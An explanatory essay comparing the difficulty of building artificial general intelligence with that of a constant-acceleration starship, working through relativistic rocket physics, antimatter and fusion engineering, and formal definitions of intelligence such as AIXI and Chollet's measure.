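# Is human-level general intelligence harder to build than things we know how to build in principle, such as a constant-acceleration spaceship?

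## What does the comparison with spaceflight claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do the range of intellectual work a human can. People trying to judge how hard AGI would be to build often compare it with other large engineering projects, and one of these is a spaceship that accelerates constantly. Nobody has built such a ship, and perhaps nobody will, but a physicist can calculate how much energy and fuel it would need and how long a voyage would take. Nobody can do the same for a mind, so sceptics conclude that AGI is harder to build.

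Their opponents answer that engineers can train ever larger systems, measure what those systems can do and keep what works, with the theory coming later or never. If so, the lack of a theory is weak evidence about how much work remains.

A constant-acceleration spaceship is a familiar idea in science fiction. *Adventures in Impractical SF* (2023) describes a 1975 magazine essay by Jim Baen about a rocket that accelerates indefinitely at 1 g, the acceleration of a falling object at the Earth's surface. Its passengers would cross enormous distances in a short time by their own clocks, while far more time passed at home. The argument comparing this ship with AGI seems to have no published source. Similar published arguments use the Moon landing, a fusion reactor or a hyperspace drive.

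### What AGI is and how people try to build it

Definitions of AGI vary. Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019) quotes one from the space engineer Andreas Hein and the novelist Stephen Baxter: an AI that can perform "a broad range of cognitive tasks at similar levels or better than humans." In *Ways to think about AGI* (May 2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans recalls the old joke that AI is whatever does not work yet, because people call it software once it does. A calculator does superhuman arithmetic but nothing else, and researchers came to use "AGI" for the broader ability that people have. The term doesn't specify which tasks count, or whether the machine has to match an average person or an expert, so two people can disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

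Most leading AI systems today are built on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a long calculation that depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers train it to predict text, without programming in rules of grammar or facts about geography. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes the probability of each possible next token from the tokens before it.

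Training starts from random parameters. Suppose the training text contains "The capital of France is Paris", and the network, having processed the first five words, assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The error on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.9 the error would be only about 0.11. Calculus gives, for every parameter at once, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error, and the training program moves each parameter a little way in that direction:

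θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the average error over a batch of text, ∇L for the slope of L with respect to each parameter, and η for the size of the step. In this method, called gradient descent, the program repeats the step many times, over trillions of tokens in the largest runs. Developers then usually train the network further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

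Engineers choose the network's architecture, the data and the measure of error to reduce, and gradient descent finds the parameters. They can do this without an account of what intelligence is. Nobody can yet fully explain from the finished parameters how the network does what it does.

Scaling means giving such a system more parameters, data and computation with little change of method. Engineers measure the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token of text, so training a network of 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, an essay that predicts continued progress, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that linear gains in accuracy take exponentially more computation. For example,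 if raising accuracy by one step takes ten times as much computation, raising it by two steps takes a hundred times as much.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the sceptic's argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. From established physics we can derive what a constant-acceleration ship would need.
2. From no established theory can we derive what a general intelligence would need.
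3. A thing whose requirements nobody can derive is harder to build than a thing whose requirements we can derive.
4. So AGI is harder to build than a constant-acceleration ship.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "harder" keeps a single meaning throughout.

Few people would dispute the physics in the argument, but it doesn't provide a design. We can use the equations of motion to calculate how much energy and fuel the ship needs, but not to work out how to build the engine, shield the ship from the gas and dust ahead of it, or keep the crew alive. The physics specifies the ship only as a customer's order would, by fixing what it must do and what it must consume.

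People who otherwise disagree support the claim about intelligence. Evans writes that we have no coherent theoretical model of general intelligence, nor of why people seem to have more of it than dogs. We also don't know why LLMs work as well as they do. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an August 2025 essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, says, "Current AIs aren't AGI. But I don't know why."

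Some sceptics object instead that AGI is poorly defined. According to World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025), a dozen computer scientists would give two dozen answers if asked what AGI is, and a program must do something concrete to exist. This objection is easier to answer than Evans's, because a committee could give engineers a target by agreeing on a list of jobs and a pass mark. The engineers would still have no way to derive what reaching that target requires or how far away they are.

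Other sceptics go further and say that something specific is missing. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a forum post from April 2025, lists among its reasons that AGI seems to need deep scientific discoveries that could easily take many decades. The argument above does not establish this, because we might already have everything a general intelligence requires without being able to say what that is.

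The comparison relies mostly on the general rule that things are harder to build when their requirements can't be derived. This is false as a universal rule. An engineer could estimate the steel needed for a bridge from Lisbon to New York, but nobody will build one, and bakers raised bread for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was. A sceptic could instead make the weaker claim that very ambitious projects tend to go worse when their builders cannot say what a solution would look like. That is plausible, and historical examples could support or undermine it. The physicist David Deutsch takes the much stricter position that the theory has to come first.

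### Moon rockets, aircraft and fusion reactors

The Moon landing is the natural example for the modest version. In the early 1960s engineers argued about whether to fly straight to the surface or to dock two craft in lunar orbit, but hardly anyone was confused about what kind of thing would solve the problem. AI researchers, many of them very able, have had no such agreement, and have tried one approach after another since the 1950s without solving the problem. This is a reason to think the problem is subtle, but not that only theory can solve it. One can consistently believe that landing on the Moon was easier than building human-level general intelligence, and that the best way to build it is with systems that learn rather than systems whose makers write in each skill by hand.

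Evans also builds his essay around the Apollo programme. Its engineers had theories of gravity and rocket engineering. They could model the pressure in a combustion chamber, and they knew what would happen if they made a rocket 25 per cent bigger. Given the Saturn rocket's weight, thrust and fuel, Isaac Newton could in principle have calculated whether it would arrive. Evans finds no equivalent for LLMs. He says we do not know how large they can get or how far they have to go, but developers keep enlarging them and they do seem to be getting close. His answer to whether they will get there is "Maybe, yes!"

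Evans knows of no physical law against AGI, and he does not deny that the present method could produce it. He also reports the reply that AI may be in an empirical stage, as mechanics was when Galileo made observations that Newton later explained. He objects that nobody can tell how far away AGI is. In his comparison, observers can see the rocket rising but do not know where the Moon is. He thinks nobody can plot people and ChatGPT on one chart and extend the line until they meet.

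*Do confident short timelines make sense?* includes one attempt to draw such a line. It grades the writing of successive models by school level, from elementary school for GPT-1 in 2018 to graduate school for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. One caveat in the same passage is that GPT-4 scored very well on a mathematics test for university applicants but still made elementary mistakes in arithmetic. School level is a useful measure of a child because a child who writes at a certain level can normally do many other things at that level too. This link was weak for the models, which is a large part of what worried Evans.

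The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a stronger claim in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, an essay published in December 2020, about two years before ChatGPT. He compares AI research since 1956 to early flight with balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) to an engine with enough power for its weight to fly an aeroplane. He expects aeroplanes to transform the world. In his analogy, however, human-level intelligence is on the Moon, and no improvement to an aeroplane will reach it because a rocket works by different principles. He allows that the two technologies overlap somewhat.

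Brooks adds that, for intelligence, we do not know how deep our gravity well is. Among planets of the same density, surface gravity is proportional to diameter. On an Earth twice as wide, he writes, today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit, and on one four times as wide chemical rockets might never be enough. Two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly for or against reaching the Moon with chemical rockets, because nobody knew how the energy in chemical reactions compared with the pull of the Earth. He thinks we are in the same position with intelligence, because we cannot estimate how difficult a technology is when we do not know what the technology is.

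This is the most useful part of the essay, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest. If nobody knows what the technology of human-level intelligence will look like, it is hard to see how Brooks can be sure it won't be a much larger version of what we have. The analogy assumes that present systems correspond to aeroplanes, but provides no evidence for this. Brooks acknowledges that he held the belief before he found the analogy. He kept his doubts after chatbots arrived. In a later interview, Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, he treats LLMs as accomplished producers of bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech that requires no belief about what is true.

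A reader who commented under Brooks's essay objected to the comparison for a different reason. The space between the Earth and the Moon is mostly empty, but between present AI and human-level AI there should be many partial systems that are useful in themselves and informative about what a mind is. The reader suggested a better comparison would be the synthesis of organic molecules, which people once thought required a vital force and chemists then achieved bit by bit. The reader also conceded to Brooks that useful intermediate results could encourage researchers to continue with an approach that will never reach human-level AI.

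The comparison with nuclear fusion is the closest in form to the starship argument. World of Weird Things points out that fusion happens in every star and that we know exactly why it is difficult on Earth. A star's gravity crushes atomic nuclei together despite their electrical repulsion. A reactor has no such gravity, so its operators have to heat the fuel to between 100 and 150 million degrees, and our materials and tools cannot yet keep it there. According to this account, we know neither what the goal is for AGI nor what stands in the way. The comparison omits that general intelligence also occurs in nature, in people. In that respect AGI is more like fusion than like a starship, since no starship exists.

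The writer Venkatesh Rao goes furthest, arguing in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021) that expecting AGI from better AI is roughly like expecting better and better aeroplanes to turn into a time machine or a hyperspace drive. He does not think that AGI is a well-posed concept or that humans are general intelligences. If he is right, the starship comparison fails too, because AGI is not defined well enough to compare with a starship. His objection is strongest against the idea of a machine that could solve any problem. It is much weaker against the idea of a machine that can do what human workers do, which is a demanding standard but one that billions of people meet.

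### Three meanings of "harder"

People call a project harder if it is likely to be finished later, is less certain to succeed, or costs more. These often go together, but in the starship argument a project can be harder in one sense without being harder in the others.

If "harder" means later to arrive, a paper by Keith Wiley of the University of Washington, reported by Centauri Dreams (2011), argues that interstellar propulsion is harder than AGI. Wiley tried to work out the order in which the technologies for interstellar travel would appear, and judged propulsion and navigation the hardest to solve. Assuming no breakthrough in propulsion, he expected AGI to arrive decades to over a century before anyone solved it. His evidence was that AI research was under way and experts were willing to discuss dates for AGI, while no expert in any field was predicting when construction of a starship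 would begin.

The amount of activity in a field is a poor guide to how close it is to success. Evans recalls that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human general intelligence in three to eight years. Wiley may still be right that AGI will come before the starship, but for a reason that has little to do with difficulty. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes a view in which AI systems first take over AI research, improve very quickly, and then build technologies now confined to science fiction within a couple of years. Epoch AI, a research organisation, is unsure about the last step, because it depends on how hard each technology is to develop. But if anything like this happens, AGI will come first because it is the tool that builds the starship, and this order won't show that AGI was easier to build.

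If "harder" means less certain to succeed, the missing theory matters. Someone who cannot derive a project's requirements has to allow for a wide range of outcomes, from success soon to failure for a century. So the sceptic has shown that we should be uncertain about when general intelligence will be built. This doesn't settle whether we should expect it late. Knowing the requirements doesn't guarantee good odds either. The inhabitants of Brooks's larger Earth could understand the physics of rockets perfectly and conclude from it that their rockets will not fly. Similarly, we might know everything a constant-acceleration spaceship needs and be nearly certain that nobody will build one.

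Finally, "harder" could mean more expensive, and here the argument is weakest. We don't know what AGI would cost, but the estimates people have attempted are not prohibitive. A crude estimate of the brain's computing rate multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and 10² signals a second, which gives 10¹⁷ operations a second. A leading AI chip manages around 10¹⁵, so about a hundred chips would match it. The estimate could be far too low, because neurons may do much more than pass on signals. It also covers only running a mind, not finding the right program, which is where the missing theory would help. Still, we know of nothing that sets a high minimum price for AGI, whereas conservation of energy sets a minimum on the energy the ship needs, which anyone can calculate from its mass and the length of the voyage.

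## How hard is a ship that accelerates constantly at 1 g?

A rocket moves forward by throwing mass backward. If it expels a small mass dm at a speed vₑ relative to itself, conservation of momentum means that the remaining mass m speeds up by vₑ · dm/m. Adding up all these small steps gives the ordinary rocket equation:

m₀/m₁ = exp(Δv/vₑ)

Here Δv is the total change in speed, m₀ the mass at departure and m₁ the mass when the fuel has run out. The quantity m₀/m₁ is the mass ratio.

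One hour at 1 g adds 9.81 × 3,600 metres per second, or about 35.3 km/s, to a ship's speed. The best chemical engines burn hydrogen with oxygen and have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s, so the ship's mass at departure must be exp(35.3/4.5), or about 2,600, times its mass when empty. A ship that weighs one tonne empty would have to weigh nearly as much at departure as a fully fuelled Saturn V.

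A second hour multiplies the mass by 2,600 again, to more than six million tonnes, because the rocket has to carry the second hour's fuel during the first. For a whole day at 1 g, the mass ratio is around 10⁸². Real chemical rockets fire for minutes and then coast, and none could keep up 1 g for a day, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kg of ordinary matter.

Constant acceleration is attractive because it shortens the journey. A ship that travels a distance d by speeding up for the first half, turning round and braking for the second half takes 2√(d/a), where a is the acceleration. Mars is about 55 million km from Earth at its closest and 400 million km at its farthest. At 1 g the trip would take between 1.7 and 4.7 days, compared with most of a year for today's probes, and the passengers would feel their normal weight almost all the way.

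### Time and distance near the speed of light

After about a year at 1 g, Newton's formula would have the ship moving faster than light, so a voyage to another star needs special relativity. Gibbs (1996) sets out the equations in a physics FAQ. Let a be the acceleration that the passengers feel, T the time on their clocks, t the time on Earth, d the distance as people on Earth measure it, and c the speed of light. Then, for a ship starting from rest:

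t = (c/a) · sinh(aT/c)

d = (c²/a) · [cosh(aT/c) − 1]

v = c · tanh(aT/c)

The hyperbolic functions are sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2, cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, and tanh x = sinh x / cosh x. At 1 g, c/a is 0.968 years and c²/a is 0.968 light years.

Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is 4.37 light years away, so the ship turns round after 2.185 light years. Putting that distance into the second equation gives cosh(aT/c) = 1 + 2.185/0.968 = 3.256, so aT/c = 1.849. The first half of the voyage takes 0.968 × 1.849 = 1.79 years by the ship's clocks and 0.968 × sinh(1.849) = 3.00 years by clocks on Earth. The speed at the turning point is tanh(1.849), or 0.952 of the speed of light. Braking takes as long as accelerating, so the whole voyage takes 3.6 years on board and 6.0 years on Earth.

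### The fuel for a perfect rocket

The faster the exhaust, the less fuel a rocket needs, and nothing is faster than light. The best possible engine would therefore turn all its fuel into light and send all of it out of the back. Physicists call this a photon rocket. Gibbs derives its fuel consumption from two conservation laws. Suppose a fuel mass M brings a payload m from rest to speed v, and let E be the energy of the light that the engine emits. Energy and momentum are the same before and after, so:

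(M + m)c² = γmc² + E

E/c = γmv

Here γ is cosh(aT/c), the factor by which the moving ship's energy exceeds its energy at rest. Eliminating E gives a mass ratio of γ(1 + v/c). For constant acceleration this equals cosh(aT/c) + sinh(aT/c), which simplifies to:

(M + m)/m = exp(aT/c)

The ship needs a mass ratio of exp(1.849), or 6.36, to reach the turning point. It needs the same ratio again to stop, so the ratio for the whole trip is 6.36², or 40.4. Each kilogram that arrives at Alpha Centauri therefore needs about 39.4 kg of fuel at departure.

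Gibbs works out longer voyages in the same way. His figure for the nearest star is slightly lower because he rounds the distance to 4.3 light years.

| Destination | Distance (light years) | Years on board, stopping there | Fuel per kg of payload, flying past | Fuel per kg of payload, stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.3 | 3.6 | 10 kg | 38 kg |
| Vega | 27 | 6.6 | 57 kg | 886 kg |
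| Centre of the galaxy | 30,000 | 20 | 62 tonnes | 955,000 tonnes |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2,000,000 | 28 | 4,100 tonnes | 4.2 billion tonnes |

The laws of physics allow a crew accelerating at 1 g to reach another galaxy within a working lifetime, though millions of years would pass on Earth. The fuel required grows exponentially with the time on board, even with a perfect engine.

Nuclear fuel falls far short of this. Fusion turns only about 0.4 per cent of the fuel's mass into energy. If all that energy went into moving the exhaust, it would leave the ship at about 9 per cent of the speed of light. The mass ratio for Alpha Centauri would then be exp(3.70/0.089), or about 10¹⁸, and a 100-tonne ship would need fuel comparable in mass to the Moon.

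### Antimatter, energy and power

The only known way to turn fuel entirely into energy on demand is to annihilate matter with antimatter, which consists of particles like the ordinary ones but with opposite charge, such as the antiproton. The ship needs 39.4 kg of fuel for each kilogram it delivers. Half of that fuel can be ordinary matter, and the other half, about 19.7 kg, must be antimatter.

A ship that weighs 100 tonnes on arrival would need about 3,940 tonnes of fuel, half of it antimatter. By E = mc², that fuel holds 3.5 × 10²³ joules. The world's total energy supply passed 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's annual review, as reported in Qazinform's *Renewables lead global energy growth for first time*. The fuel for one voyage therefore holds about 590 times the world's annual energy supply. Even perfectly efficient manufacturing would take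 that much energy, because physicists make antimatter by turning energy into particles, and every antiparticle comes with an ordinary particle of the same mass.

Actual antimatter production is far from perfectly efficient. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, protons strike a metal target, and about four proton–antiproton pairs emerge for every million collisions. According to an older CERN page, making antimatter takes about a billion times the energy stored in its mass. At that rate, making the ship's antimatter would take the world's entire energy supply for about 300 billion years, roughly twenty times the age of the universe. By the same page's estimate, the electricity for a single gram would cost more than a million billion euros, several times the world economy's annual output.

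Antimatter production is tiny today. CERN's *Antimatter* page reports an output of about 400 million antiprotons an hour, of which the experiments capture about a tenth. A year of continuous operation would deliver 3.5 trillion antiprotons, weighing about six trillionths of a gram. Annihilating them would release about 500 joules, enough to run a 100-watt bulb for five seconds. The page also gives an annual total of 300 billion antiprotons, which disagrees with its own hourly rate and with the 500 joules. To collect the ship's antimatter in a century, production would have to rise by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁸.

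CERN's ALPHA experiment can now make 15,000 atoms of antihydrogen in a night, eight times faster than before, according to heise online's *10 Years Ago Still Science Fiction*. But even a perfect process for making antimatter would reduce the energy needed by a factor of half a billion at most, and would still use the 590 years of world energy supply.

The engine's power is a separate problem. Light with energy E carries momentum E/c, so a beam of power P pushes with a force of P/c. One newton of thrust therefore takes 300 megawatts. Accelerating one kilogram at 1 g takes 9.81 newtons, or about 3 gigawatts, which is roughly the heat output of a large nuclear power reactor. The 100-tonne ship would use nearly 300 terawatts when almost out of fuel, about 15 times the world's average rate of energy use. Fully fuelled at departure, it would use about 600 times the world's rate.

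A ship could avoid some of this by leaving its fuel behind. Gibbs mentions pushing it with a gamma-ray laser from home, or scooping up hydrogen on the way and fusing it. But however it is propelled, a 100-tonne ship at 0.952 of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 2 × 10²² joules, about 34 years of the world's energy supply. This flight plan needs at least that much energy. A laser at home also gives the ship no obvious way to stop.

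### What the equations leave out

All these numbers are for a ship with a working engine. Several of its parts have no design that engineers could show would work, even with unlimited money.

Storing the antimatter is one problem. Antiprotons repel one another because they carry the same charge. Packing one gram of them into a ball one metre in radius would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ joules, roughly half a million times the energy the gram would release by annihilating. The fuel would therefore have to be electrically neutral, probably frozen antihydrogen, which nobody has made. Magnets can hold antihydrogen because its atoms are slightly magnetic. The ship would need about 10²⁸ antiprotons per kilogram of payload, but CERN estimates that current technology could hold at most about 100,000 antihydrogen atoms with magnets. CERN's largest traps for charged particles hold about a billion particles.

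CERN's BASE experiment is the state of the art in moving antimatter. *Antiproton storage and transport records achieved* (Prisma++, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the team drove a trap holding 92 antiprotons about eight kilometres around the site by truck without losing any. They then stored the antiprotons for over a month at a pressure below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ millibars. This is an achievement for precision measurement, but a fuel tank would need the same near-perfect isolation for tonnes of antimatter next to a running engine.

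The engine is also poorly understood. Protons and antiprotons annihilate into gamma rays and short-lived particles called pions, and no known material reflects gamma rays of such high energy. An engine could use magnets to direct the charged pions and let the rest escape, but this lowers its effective exhaust speed to about 0.58 of the speed of light. The mass ratio for a trip to Alpha Centauri then rises from 40 to nearly 600. Waste heat is an equally serious problem. If the ship absorbed even a thousandth of the engine's power, each kilogram of the ship would take in 3 megawatts, enough to boil steel within seconds. In space, the ship can lose that heat only by radiating it or ejecting hot material, and both add mass.

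The ship would also run into gas and dust. Interstellar space contains very roughly 0.1 to 1 hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre. At top speed, these atoms would strike the front of the ship as radiation carrying 30 to 300 kilowatts per square metre, which would kill an unshielded passenger within seconds. A one-milligram grain of dust would hit with the energy of nearly 50 tonnes of TNT. Most interstellar dust grains are far smaller, but nobody can tell from Earth how many larger ones lie on the route.

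Gibbs adds that after a few years at 1 g, the faint microwave radiation that fills space would become hot enough, as seen from the ship, to melt any known material. This matters only on longer voyages. On the way to Alpha Centauri, the radiation ahead would reach only about 17 degrees above absolute zero. Reaching the melting point of the most heat-resistant materials would take around seven years of continuous acceleration.

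### Controlled fusion as a milder case

Physicists can also derive a target for fusion reactors, and people have come much closer to reaching it. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they make a helium nucleus and a neutron. The neutron escapes with about four fifths of the energy. The helium nucleus keeps the rest and heats the surrounding plasma, a hot gas of free nuclei and electrons. If this heats the plasma faster than it cools, the reaction sustains itself.

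The British engineer John Lawson turned this balance into a criterion in the 1950s. Suppose each cubic metre contains n fuel nuclei, half of each kind, at a temperature T measured in units of energy. The nuclei fuse at a rate of (n²/4)⟨σv⟩, where ⟨σv⟩ expresses how readily they react at that temperature, and each reaction leaves an energy Eα in the plasma. The plasma's heat is 3nT, and it leaks away over a time τ, the confinement time. Ignoring other losses, fusion keeps up if:

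(n²/4)⟨σv⟩Eα ≥ 3nT/τ, or nτ ≥ 12T/(⟨σv⟩Eα)

At about 170 million degrees, measured reaction rates put the threshold for nτ at around 2 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. A magnetic confinement reactor might hold 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a few millionths of the density of air, for about two seconds. A laser can instead crush a pellet to an enormous density for less than a billionth of a second. The same criterion applies to both methods and measures exactly how far each has to go.

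The National Ignition Facility (NIF), part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the first laboratory to reach ignition. Its 192 laser beams heat a small container, which emits X-rays that make a fuel capsule implode. On 5 December 2022 a shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy. OKDIARIO's *California fires the world's largest energy laser at a target* reports that a shot in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of just over four, and that the facility had achieved ignition ten times by October 2025.

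Later work suggests that ignition no longer depends on luck. Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers cut windows into the container to let out X-rays for testing materials. The change risked spoiling the implosion, but the fuel still ignited and released 2.4 megajoules.

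NIF began its ignition campaign with simulations that predicted success, but the campaign ended in 2012 without reaching ignition. The capsule's shell was mixing with the fuel, and the implosions were less symmetrical than the designers had expected. The best shots of 2013 released less than 20 kilojoules. Ignition took almost another decade of adjusting capsules and laser pulses.

*Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) describes a new capsule design for the same facility. The capsule's carbon shell contains tungsten to protect the fuel from premature heating. Simulations showed that the sharp edges of the tungsten layer could cause mixing, so the researchers made the tungsten concentration rise and fall gradually. The neutron yield rose to as much as 2.2 times that of the closest comparable shot.

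Magnetic fusion has relied even more on trial and measurement. In 1982 researchers found that a plasma given enough heating power suddenly becomes much better at holding its heat. They could not reliably explain how much power this takes. A model that predicts the required power came only in 2026, from the Swiss university EPFL, according to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026). In the meantime, engineers knew from theory what conditions they needed but relied on experiments to learn how to reach them, designing large machines with formulas fitted to data from smaller ones.

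ITER, an international reactor under construction in southern France, is the largest of these machines. Its designers intend it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but not to generate electricity. Under the schedule its managers presented in 2024, research begins in 2034 and operation with deuterium and tritium begins in 2039.

Private companies promise faster progress. Inertia Enterprises (2026), which has raised $450 million, announced a partnership with Livermore in April 2026 to turn NIF's approach into a power plant. Pacific Fusion, which compresses fuel with huge electrical pulses, broke ground on a research facility in Albuquerque in August 2026 (NNSA, 2026). According to the trade magazine POWER, one of Pacific Fusion's prototypes has fired more than 3,000 times, and the company's co-founder talks of "a credible shot at high-yield, high-gain fusion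 this decade."

The companies' measured results are much more modest. *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (Proctor, 2026) reports that Fuse claims a private-company record of 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot. Each neutron comes from one fusion reaction or at most a few, so the shot released only a few joules. NIF's record shot produced about two million times as many neutrons. General Fusion announced in October 2026 that it had heated a plasma past 12 million degrees, according to *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (MindLounge, 2026). A deuterium–tritium reactor needs about ten times that temperature, and its plasma must also be dense enough and stay hot for long enough.

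Even NIF is far from being a power plant. Its lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, and the record shot returned about 3 per cent of that energy. According to OKDIARIO, a laser power plant would need to fire 5 to 20 shots a second, whereas NIF fires at most a few times a day. The plant would also have to breed its own tritium, replace parts damaged by neutrons and sell electricity at a competitive price.

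### What a theory supplies

Known physics allows both fusion and a starship that accelerates constantly at 1 g. The Sun would show that fusion is possible even without the theory, but relativity is the only assurance that such a voyage is possible. It applies to the ship's motion and doesn't establish that the ship's parts would work.

The theory also gives a list of requirements. A fusion engineer can aim for a temperature, a density and a confinement time, and can tell when a proposal falls short before anyone pays for it. A starship designer can rule out chemical and fusion engines with a few lines of arithmetic. AI researchers have no equivalent way of showing on paper that a design could never become generally intelligent.

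Finally, engineers can measure the gap between what they have and what they need, which lets outsiders check whether a field is making progress. The size of a gap in joules or seconds doesn't directly predict how many years of work remain, as NIF's missed target in 2012 showed. Fusion's gap has been measurable since the 1950s and has narrowed a great deal. NIF's best yield rose about 500-fold between 2013 and 2025, and the remaining gap to a plant that returns as much energy as it draws is a factor of about 35. The starship's gap is also measurable, but it is far larger. A single voyage would need about 10¹⁸ times today's antimatter production, and centuries of the world's energy even if every step worked perfectly.

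## Is there a theory of intelligence?

A theory of intelligence could do any of four jobs:

1. Define the target, so that people can agree on whether a given machine has reached it.
2. Yield a design, or at least rule some designs out.
3. Predict how well a system will perform from the resources that go into it.
4. Measure how much work remains.

Physics does all of this for the constant-acceleration ship except supply a complete design, so it would be unfair to demand one from a theory of intelligence. The sceptic's comparison depends mainly on the other three jobs.

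### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious candidate is a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). The paper reduces various experts' definitions of intelligence to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

In Legg and Hutter's setting, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can do better. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test fits this form.

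They then add up the agent's performance over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, which is a similar rule for observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
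- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and continues with 58.

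The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions earned rewards would score higher because it would learn a little in almost every environment.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. Before each action, AIXI weights every environment in E by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far. It then works through all possible continuations and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

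Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. If one could, someone could write a short program that goes through all strings of bits in order, finds the first with a complexity above a million bits, and prints it. But this program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would be below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

Even if we knew K, the planning would be infeasible. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations per turn, looking 20 turns ahead means considering 10⁴⁰ futures. A machine that checked 10¹⁷ futures per second would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ years, more than 200,000 times the age of the universe.

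A definition can be useful even if nobody can calculate with it exactly, and Legg and Hutter present theirs as a definition rather than a practical test. The weighting is a more serious difficulty, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but 20 bits is enough to change a weight by a factor of about a million. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that even AIXI can perform terribly with an unfortunate choice of language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

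We also don't know where humans fall on the formula's scale. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, so a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Without a human score, nobody can use Υ to measure how far a machine is from human level.

Legg and Veness believed that researchers could not reliably measure progress towards general intelligence without a more precise definition of intelligence. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they tried to make a practical test of intelligence by running agents in a random sample of environments. The test can compare small learning programs, but researchers have not adopted it to measure progress towards AGI.

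AIXI and the photon rocket are both ideal limits that no real machine will beat. We can use the photon rocket to calculate the minimum fuel a given voyage needs, but nobody has used AIXI to calculate the minimum computation that human-level intelligence needs.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or write it into the program by hand. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details, his formula is:

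intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a task's solution that the learner can't get by fitting the examples it has seen. Priors are the information about the task that the system had at the start, and experience is the information it has taken in while learning. If two programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing chess equally well, but one needed a hundred games and the other ten million, the first is far more intelligent in this sense.

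Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute his measure exactly either. He claims a narrower scope for it than Legg and Hutter do for theirs, considering only the kinds of tasks people can do. He wants to compare machines with people on tests that assume only the basic knowledge small children have, such as the ideas of an object and a number.

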